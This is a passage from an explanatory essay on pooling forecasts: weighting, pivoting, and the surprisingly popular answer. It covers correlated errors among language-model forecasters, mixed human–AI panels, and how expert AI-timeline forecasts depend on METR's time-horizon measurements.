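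Not everyone accepts this explanation of the puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe work by Zischke and co-authors in which, as samples grow, all the variability comes from estimating the forecasting models and none from estimating the weights. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests often can't detect better weights. In one of their simulations the best weight was 0.25, but with fewer than 1,000 observations the test detected its advantage over equal weights less than half the time. They avoid the puzzle by estimating the models and the weights together, which works for someone who controls the models but not for someone pooling the forecasts of a panel of people. In the table above, the accuracy lost by estimating weights also disappears with long records, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, and neither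 would help someone with 15 quarters of data.

A long record helps in estimating weights only if the future resembles the past. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists sudden changes in the economy as another likely reason why estimated weights do badly. For example, a large weight estimated from a forecaster's record in calm years may be too large in a crisis.

### One correlation for the whole panel

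*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes a compromise between estimating every covariance and ignoring them all. The pooler estimates each expert's accuracy separately but assumes that every pair of experts has the same error correlation. With ten experts, the pooler estimates 11 numbers instead of 55.

The common correlation affects how much a weaker forecaster can contribute. Suppose three forecasters have typical errors of 1, 1 and 2. The weakest gets a weight of 11% if the pooler assumes no correlation, 1% at a correlation of 0.3, and −9% at 0.5.

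The heuristic did better than other methods on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short records. However, it cannot detect near-duplicates, so it would give Ana, Ben and Cleo the same weight even though Ana and Ben make nearly the same errors. The resulting loss is small for that panel.

Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, derive the correlation between forecasters from the difficulty of the questions, since people tend to go wrong together on hard ones. Their model estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. With 85 forecasters and 180 questions, it had better Brier scores than related models, including ones that treat forecasters as independent and so become overconfident.

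### Asking forecasters what the others will say

In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley (2016) proposed a method called pivoting for questions with no track record, and later developed it with Jack Soll. Each person gives a forecast and predicts the average forecast of everyone else.

The ten people measuring a field, who share the surveyor's figure and have one measurement each, show how it works.

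1. Each person reports the midpoint between the surveyor's figure and their own measurement.
2. Each then predicts the average of the other nine reports. Half of that average will be the surveyor's figure, which they know. The other half will come from measurements they haven't seen, and their best guess for those is their own estimate of the length.
3. That estimate is itself half the surveyor's figure. The prediction therefore puts a weight of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on the surveyor's figure and 1/4 on the person's own measurement.
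4. The pooler averages the reports, averages the predictions, and moves the average report away from the average prediction by the full difference between them.

If the surveyor's figure is 102 metres and the reports average 101, as before, the predictions average 101.5. The pooler moves the average report half a metre away from the predictions, to 100.5, which is close to the best estimate of 100.2. The pooler doesn't need to know the surveyor's figure. That figure has more weight in the predictions than in the reports, so the difference between their averages shows which way it shifts the reports.

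Moving by the full difference changes the weight on the surveyor's figure from 1/2 to 1/4, and the error variance becomes (1/4)² + (3/4)²/10, or 0.119. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the general formulas. Palley and Soll call the full difference the minimal pivot, and a pooler who knew how much private evidence the panel had would move further. In the example, the best move is 1.64 times the difference for ten people and twice the difference for a very large panel.

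| Pooled forecast | Weight on the surveyor's figure | Error variance, ten people | Error variance, very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reports | 1/2 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Minimal pivot (full difference) | 1/4 | 0.119 | 0.0625 |
| Neutral pivot (twice the difference) | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Best possible | 1/11 for ten people | 0.091 | 0 |

The pooler usually doesn't know how much private evidence there is, so Rilling looked for the largest move that is safe for any large panel. If the average gives private evidence a weight of *a*, moving by *m* times the difference multiplies the error from shared evidence by 1 − *ma*. Since *a* can't exceed 1, moving by twice the difference never makes this error larger, but moving by three times the difference can. At *a* = 0.9, tripling would make the error 1.7 times as large, in the opposite direction.

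Rilling tested the rules on 12 sets of data from earlier experiments. Doubling the difference beat the simple average in all 12, and in eight it beat every other method tested, including the minimal pivot. These are typical errors for some of the sets:

| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of pictured groceries | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
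| Biased coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Biased coins, some people have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Basketball tournament, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Basketball tournament, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

The gains were large for coins, where the experimenters gave people exactly the mix of shared and private evidence that the theory assumes. Only the basketball sets concern real future events, and the gains there were 1% to 3%. These results are weak evidence for using pivoting on economic or political forecasts.

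People's answers also depart from the theory. In the coin experiment in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll found that participants' own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts were both skewed toward 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. The minimal pivot therefore helped most when the coin was nearly fair and less when it was heavily biased. Extremizing should help most with heavily biased coins.

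### Honest predictions, made before anyone sees the rest

If everyone repeats their own forecast as their prediction of the others' forecasts, the difference is zero and pivoting returns the simple average. The same happens if forecasters can see the panel's current average, because they will predict it correctly. The pooler has to ask for both answers before showing anyone the results.

Dishonest predictions do more damage. If one of the ten people wants a higher estimate, they can lower their prediction of the others by 20 metres. This raises the minimal pivot by 2 metres and the neutral pivot by 4, while the person's own forecast still looks reasonable. Paying people for accurate predictions reduces the temptation to do this. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, proves that a forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is honest and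 the payments follow a scoring rule that rewards honesty, such as Brier's. The proof doesn't cover someone who cares more about the published number than about the payment.

Peker's own rule uses the same two answers. If the average forecast is right, then in a large panel the share of forecasts above it should equal the share of predictions above it. In the field example with a very large panel and a true length of 100 metres, half of the reports are above their average of 101, but about 98% of the predictions are. Peker's rule therefore picks the report that 98% of the other reports exceed, which is the correct 100 metres. With ten people, the rule would pick one of the lowest reports. Peker found that it works best with moderate to large panels whose members disagree.

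*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, by Palley and Satopää, instead uses the predictions to weight each person's forecast. It looks for weights that make the panel's combined prediction of the average as accurate as possible. In the field example, the predictions average 101.5 and the reports average 101, so the weights must favour people whose predictions were low, who also had low measurements of their own. Once the weighted predictions average 101, the weighted reports average 100.

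Unlike a single adjustment to the whole panel, this weighting can account for differences in knowledge between forecasters. It outperformed earlier methods in simulations and experiments, though in Rilling's comparison the neutral pivot had lower errors in 10 of the 12 sets. The software's documentation, R Documentation's *Knowledge-Weighted Estimate*, gives a minimum of five forecasters.

### The surprisingly popular answer

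*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a simpler version for questions with a few possible answers. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The pooled answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. RetailWire reports that only a third of a group of MIT students correctly said no. The students had expected only 23% to do so, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. People who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't, whereas people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them.

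Asking people how confident they are isn't enough. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that produce identical votes and identical confidence but have opposite answers. In both, two thirds of people say yes and are 67% confident, while the rest say no and are 83% confident. The people are ideal reasoners who know how likely each vote is if the answer is yes and if it is no. Working through their numbers gives:

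| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction of that share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No method that sees only votes and confidence could get both questions right.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which the researchers had measured confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

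In the art price judgments, the shared evidence is the common knowledge that most paintings sell for modest sums. Each person sensibly allows for this when judging an unfamiliar painting, so a vote counts the same fact once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting the price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to rate a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

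These successes were all on questions that already had an answer when people voted. Nobody knows who will win the next election in the way that somebody may know Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec and colleagues say the method finds the best answer given the evidence people have, which will be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

### Bias, information and noise

A lower Brier score doesn't show why a pooling rule helped. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues use four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to split the improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so bias is a general tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Information is how closely the forecasts follow signals that bear on the outcome, and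 noise is how much they respond to irrelevant ones. A statistical model estimates all three for individual forecasters and for the pooled forecast, which it treats as another forecaster.

For untrained people working alone, averaging probabilities 30 days before the outcome improved the Brier score by roughly 0.05. Lower noise improved the score by 0.07, while added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. Averaging on a scale much like log-odds avoided most of the added bias, but its gain still came almost entirely from lower noise. Larger panels helped a little, mostly by reducing noise.

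Another rule, Satopää's regularized Bayesian aggregator, tries to estimate how much of a panel's disagreement is noise and how much comes from separate evidence. It then moves the pooled forecast away from a starting point, 50% in this study, and moves it further when the panel is larger. It had the largest overall gains of the statistical rules that need no track record, and only about half of those gains came from reducing noise. Well before the outcome, correcting bias contributed more of the rest than merging evidence did. Closer to the outcome, merging evidence contributed more, which Satopää and colleagues attribute to the news that attentive forecasters pick up as an event approaches.

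The rule did worse than the simpler average on the log-odds-like scale when almost everyone in the panel belonged to one team. Disagreement within a team is nearly all noise, but the rule always treats some of it as a sign of separate evidence. Before choosing a rule, a pooler therefore needs to know whether the forecasters have talked to one another. The three-way split also depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe noise or information directly.

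### Mistakes that nobody suspects

If everyone on a panel weighs an ox on a scale that reads 40 lb heavy, and nobody knows, their forecasts and their predictions of the others' average are all 40 lb too high. The difference between the average forecast and the average prediction is the same as it would be with an accurate scale, so pivoting also gives an answer 40 lb too high. Weights based on past errors don't help either, because any set of weights that adds up to 1 passes on the whole 40 lb.

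A pooler can use forecasters' track record to find a constant error and subtract it. This works only if the error repeats, and the shared error in US polls can change direction from one election to the next.

The surprisingly popular method can't overturn a unanimous mistake. If everybody gives the wrong answer, the right answer gets no votes, so it can't be more popular than people predicted. No US agency dissented on Iraqi biological weapons in 2002, so asking each one to predict the others' views would not have changed the conclusion.

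Correcting for shared evidence can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose the surveyor measured the field properly, but the ten people all used the same faulty tape, which reads a metre too high. Their private measurements then share an error that none of them knows about, and pivoting gives those measurements more weight. The expected squared error is 0.53 for the simple average, 0.68 for the minimal pivot and 1.10 for the neutral pivot. The forecasts and the predictions would look the same if the tapes were accurate and the surveyor had misread the length by a metre in the other direction. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to measure the field with a different tape.

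## Pooling forecasts made by language models

The ten people who measured a field with the same faulty tape couldn't have found the fault by comparing measurements, because every measurement was off by the same metre. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may have a similar problem, since different companies build them in similar ways from much of the same text. A panel of them is also cheap. One researcher paid about $20 to $30 for three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

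On 31 yes/no questions, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the median forecast of 12 language models and that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also doesn't show how many independent forecasts the 12 models were equivalent to.

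### Why models from different companies may err alike

Companies train language models on large parts of the public internet, so the models pick up the same stories and impressions of how often things happen. Most companies then adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, which may teach different models similar habits, such as caution. The models also have similar internal designs.

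Other causes arise when someone asks for a forecast. Models whose training text ends at similar dates lack information about the same later events, so those events can make all their forecasts less accurate. Forecasting systems make up for this by searching the news, but they share evidence if they all find the same articles, and they share a mistake if they all misread an article in the same way.

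### Three models on 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. Each model forecast 568 yes/no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, given the question and some background but no news. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". The error correlations between pairs were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77.

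He puts the three models' effective number at about 1.3, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove that shared bias. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that the mean of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150. That is better than the best model's 0.161 and the models' average score of 0.175, but worse than the 0.084 of Metaculus's own pooled forecast.

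A correlation of 0.77 sounds like strong evidence that the models think alike. It's weaker than that because all three errors on a question include the same outcome. As with the forecasters who each peeked at a different die, even calibrated models with wholly separate information would have correlated errors. How correlated depends on their Brier scores and on the share of questions that resolved yes, which Spiro doesn't report. If the models were calibrated and scored 0.175, the figures would be:

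| Share of questions resolving yes | Error correlation with wholly separate information | Correlation between forecasts implied by 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 36% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.80 | below zero |

The middle row uses the share in Sevilla's sample of 899 Metaculus questions. If we assume that share, an error correlation of 0.77 is only about a quarter of the way from completely separate information to identical forecasts.

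The table is a rough guide because the models weren't calibrated. Random noise in their forecasts would lower the error correlation, so they could share much more information than the last column suggests. The correlation between the forecasts themselves would help show how much they share, but Spiro gives only the correlation between errors. The effective number of 1.2 for a plain average still holds, because it depends on how correlated the errors are, whatever the cause.

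Some of the models had probably also seen the answers in training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, could check 11 models, and all of them were right more often on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones, nine of them by 10 percentage points or more. To address this problem, Spiro dropped the 154 questions that all three models had got right with near certainty, and the average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. But this rule also drops questions that the models got right by good reasoning. On the remaining 414, the three models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, only a little better than always saying 50%.

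### The comparison with people

Spiro says that the errors of people in a crowd typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the models' errors several times more correlated than people's. This isn't a direct comparison, because he takes the range from a 2014 psychology paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, not from the people who answered the 568 questions.

Error correlations depend heavily on the type of question. For yes/no events that happen half the time, two calibrated forecasters can have an error correlation as low as 0.3 only if they share no information and their Brier scores are 0.147 or lower. People who add a lot of noise to their forecasts could also have a correlation that low. A fair comparison would use individual Metaculus forecasters' errors on the same questions, and I expect it would show a much smaller gap between people and language models.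 Professional economists have error correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

### Asking one model many times

Repeated runs of a single model form the most correlated panel. *AIA Forecaster* gained little from averaging ten runs. By the formula for averages, that gain corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.96 between runs, so the ten runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent forecasts.

The forecasts weren't nearly identical, though. Averaging the ten forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0042, which by the identity for the mean equals their average variance, so a typical run was 6 or 7 percentage points from the mean. That is small compared with the forecasts' errors against outcomes of 0 or 1, and much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove.

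The system's developers also tested a language model as a supervisor. When the supervisor read all ten forecasts with their reasoning and chose a final probability, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean's 0.1140, because it gave too much weight to outliers. When it instead searched for new evidence to settle the disagreements, and changed the mean only if it was highly confident, it scored 0.1125, better than the mean.

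Extremizing helped more than either. Multiplying the log-odds by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of 1.73 improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The developers think this worked because models hedge, for instance by giving 60% when 85% would be right, and they suspect that training on people's ratings causes the hedging. If so, a pooler can correct this shared error because it is consistently in the same direction.

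### Thirty estimates of one number

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied rough numerical estimates instead of forecasts. They gave 529 questions to 15 small and medium-sized models that anyone can download, and each model answered each question about 350 times. The answers ranged from tiny fractions to very large numbers, so the researchers measured errors in factors of ten.

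Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from the model's average answer. On any given question, these deviations were unrelated to one another. But each model's answers clustered around a wrong value, so across all the questions the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had been centred on the truth, it would have fallen by at least 74%.

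Two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so one answer from each of thirty models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Thirty answers from a single model would be equivalent to 1.10. Models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than models from different families, which suggests that choosing models from different companies does little to diversify a panel.

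Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why the models err together, but they rule out two simple explanations as the main one. The first is that guessing nearer the middle is sensible when unsure, and would correlate the errors even of forecasters with no connection to each other. All the models did overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about two million. But this pattern explained only 17% of the shared error within a typical model, and the average errors of different models were still correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 after it was removed. The second is mistakes in the answer key, which affected perhaps one question in 18. Leaving those questions out made little difference.

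Debate didn't help either. After models saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, their answers were 93% closer together, but their shared error hadn't changed. The students in Zurich also converged without becoming more accurate as a group. A model that revised its answer without seeing any others improved at least as much. The models were all copies of one model, so they had little new information to exchange. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies.

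### Why the third-best model was hardest to replace

Aitchison and colleagues asked which models to use when limited to five forecasts per question. Their candidates were four commercial or openly available models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and one open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. All five received the same collected news on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, so any differences in their forecasts came from how they used the news.

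Aitchison and colleagues tested all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. They scored each team on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it.

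| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it had no near-duplicate. Gemini and GPT-5 gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. A mixture of just those two beat the better one by at most 0.6 points, and adding the specially trained model raised the gain to about 2.7 points.

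These differences are small. A forecaster would gain 1.7 points on this scale by giving 70.8% instead of 70% to the actual outcome of every question. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they give no margins of error. They trust the ranking more than the sizes of the differences, but with so few questions even the ranking could be partly luck. Their measure of similarity also compares the models' forecasts rather than their errors, though the two are closely linked for calibrated forecasters.

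### Weights learned from thousands of questions

Economists rarely have enough past forecasts to estimate good weights. Language models can answer thousands of questions, so the forecast combination puzzle should be less of a problem when pooling their forecasts.

Peng and colleagues tested weighted pooling on ForecastBench, a public test that regularly puts new questions to many models. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common, learned weights for each pair on half of the questions, and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecast was at least as accurate as both members for 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for the simple mean. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's best model. With three models instead of two, this happened in 12 groups, and with four or five, in 11.

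The real advantage is probably smaller. Peng and colleagues picked the successful pairs after seeing the results, and only 28% of all pairs matched the best model. Some questions also come in related versions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first. Versions of one question could be in both halves, which would make the learned weights look better than they are. The weights also don't have to add up to 1, so they may partly correct a bias toward yes.

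Douven tested the same idea by fitting weights for 15 models on 160 older questions from the prediction site Manifold, then applying them to 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended. The weighted forecast scored 0.241 and the simple mean 0.313. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and almost none with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative.

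Douven concludes that the weights exploit differences between models' errors. That may be right, but always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, achieving most of the improvement over the mean without using the models at all. Douven also extracted a much simpler formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts, and it scored 0.243. Its probabilities always fall between 27% and 73%, and that narrow range alone may explain much of its success. A rank correlation of 0.48 among only 15 models would also turn up by chance about 7% of the time. These models had no access to news, so the result is weak evidence about systems that search for it.

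### Do abler models err more alike?

Pooling will help less as models improve if better models make more similar mistakes, and there's some evidence from outside forecasting that they do. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals, describes a study of more than 300 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was strongest among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite Kim et al. (2025) and Goel et al. (2025) for the same pattern.

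The correlation between models' errors can rise simply because the models make fewer random mistakes. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, five of which are so misleading that every model gets them wrong. Two weak models also miss 40% of the other questions at random, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.07. Two strong models miss only the five misleading questions, so their errors have a correlation of 1, although they are no more alike on those questions than the weak models are. Pooling the strong models' answers still doesn't help, because a vote can't correct mistakes that both models make.

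A better test of shared mistakes is whether models that miss a question give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that when two models missed the same multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. People would also match more often than that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but this alone seems unlikely to explain 87%. A vote among all 15 models scored below the best single model, which got 90.5% right.

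Unlike exam errors, forecasting errors are partly due to chance, and that part is common to all forecasters. A model that knows more about the future has less of this shared error, so two better forecasters with separate information should have less correlated errors, as the table of calibrated forecasters showed. It is unclear whether this outweighs the convergence of errors seen on exams. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and co-authors in which more accurate models gave forecasts closer to those of human crowds. Two good forecasters will agree more often simply because both are closer to the truth, so that finding doesn't show that their mistakes are converging.

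### Pooling people with models

People and models may have different weaknesses, so a mixed panel could beat either alone. The best evidence that it can comes from *AIA Forecaster*, which combined its system's forecasts on two sets of questions with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The system was blocked from looking up the prices.

| Questions | System alone | Market alone | Best weighted combination |
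|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 forecasts from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

In the first set, the best weights were two thirds on the market and one third on the system. Judging from the scores, their errors had a correlation of about 0.82. The system still got a third of the weight because it was nearly as accurate as the market, though a panel of forecasters with errors that correlated would seem to gain almost nothing from pooling. By the rule for two forecasters, the system would have added nothing only if the correlation had been 0.94, the ratio of the market's typical error to the system's. The 1,610 forecasts cover 322 events at five dates each, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,610 independent forecasts would be. In the second set, the system was clearly better than the market and pooling didn't help.

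Pooling also failed in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which people and models judged the prospects of new ventures. Combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone, and so did every larger group the researchers tried. However, they identified the most accurate member afterwards, which nobody can do in advance. A 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found instead that mixed groups of 2 to 16 did better than groups of only people or only models. Abels and Lenaerts describe models as individually accurate but similar, and people as less accurate but more varied. Mixing them should therefore help, provided the people aren't too much less accurate than the models.

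Schoenegger and co-authors compared two ways of combining human and model forecasts. Showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and model forecasts was more accurate. The models evidently gave the human median too little weight or used it badly.

The same problem shows up on a larger scale in ForecastBench, where half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, uses a scale on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market,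 and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests.

This matters for anyone who wants to pool these forecasts. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. The human superforecasters saw the price too, and some of their written reasons refer to it. An average of the models and the superforecasters would therefore count the price again and again, like the surveyor's figure that went into every report of the field's length. (A forecast close to the price isn't proof of copying, as Dominus says, since a good forecaster may reach the same number independently.)

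The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Even if the models and superforecasters are about equally accurate, that doesn't show whether their errors overlap, which matters when pooling their forecasts.

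### When many people consult the same model

A language model can also affect a panel of human forecasters by advising its members. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The panel's pooled forecast may not improve, however. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) warns that if an assistant anchors many people on similar numbers, averaging their forecasts cancels less of their error.

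Suppose a hundred people make forecasts whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.2. A model's forecast has an error variance of 0.5, and its error has a covariance of 0.2 with each person's error. Everyone consults the model and reports the midpoint between its forecast and their own.

| | Squared error of one person | Error correlation between people | Squared error of the average |
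|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody consults the model | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Everybody does | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Each person's squared error falls by more than half, but the squared error of their average forecast rises by a third. Nobody on the panel would notice this increase, because everyone's own record improves.

Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced human forecasts on Metaculus. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the site's pooled forecast at the start of that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The pooled forecasts had moved toward the forecasts that three language models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved toward what eventually happened, as one would expect when news arrives. After allowing for this, the estimated shift toward the models was 0.023 of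 the gap between the models and the people, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. For a 20-point gap, that is a shift of about half a point, with an interval from half a point away from the models to a point and a half toward them.

This result is little evidence that people don't absorb models' errors. Spiro calculates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and that he would need about 500 questions to have a good chance. February 2023 was only two months after ChatGPT's launch, and anyone using it then had a much weaker model than the ones whose forecasts he compared. Metaculus's forecasters are unusually skilled, and its pooled forecast is a median, so a few people copying a model would barely change it.

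Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models gave too high a probability. Before ChatGPT, their biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87, and he infers that the models had learned people's existing biases from what people wrote. On the 16 technology questions from that period, people's forecasts were 25 points too high on average, and the models' bias on technology was also 25 points. But if few of those events happened to occur, both groups would look too optimistic without either having learned from the other. After ChatGPT the correlation was −0.28, but that rests on about 60 questions and is consistent with chance.

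*Unanimously Bullish* cites a study that found trading in hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which hints that reliance on common models matters. Investors may have started making the same mistakes, or they may simply have started understanding the same difficult documents. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning forecasters to work with or without a model, then scoring each group's average forecasts over several hundred questions.

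## Pooling expert forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing nearly all office work better than people do. An AI risk forecast gives the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure how closely the errors in these forecasts are correlated, because the milestones and catastrophes haven't happened yet. Anyone pooling the forecasts has to guess the correlation from what the forecasters read, whom they trust and how they did on short-term questions.

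### Whom forecasters defer to

In October 2022, 91 readers of two websites where people discuss risks from AI named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The organisers grouped the names into clusters because some of the people named relied on the same assumptions or arguments. After seeing the results, one respondent realised that even views that had felt independent came largely from Ajeya Cotra, who had said 2040 or 2050, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had said five or seven years. The respondents were volunteers and nobody asked them why they deferred, so the survey is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

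Cotra's dates came from a report she wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. Her method, called biological anchors, used quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Anyone who adopted her date also adopted her assumption that computing power is the main obstacle.

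### One measuring instrument

By 2026 many forecasters were relying on a different input, the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is shorter. The 50% horizon has been doubling every few months, so forecasters extend the trend to guess when AI will be able to do much longer tasks.

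Several well-known forecasts depend on this trend line. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged the pace of progress by the doubling time, which he put at 135 days in 2025 and about 210 days historically. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had already measured one model at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

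A month later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Three of the four reasons they gave for the changes were new METR data or a new reading of it.

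If METR's measurements are off, all these forecasts are off together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the estimates of those times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

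Suppose the best model can do 12-hour tasks and a milestone requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to double 7.4 times. At four months per doubling, which was Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026, that takes two and a half years. At five and a half months, his previous estimate, it takes nearly three and a half. If every measured horizon is 2.3 times too long, the model needs another 1.2 doublings, which adds only five months at the faster rate. So an error in the doubling time would be the most worrying one for forecasters to share. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error, but couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

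There are other reasons to doubt that the line is straight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. There are also few tasks at the longest lengths, and the 95% interval for Cotra's 12-hour model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's own researchers report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

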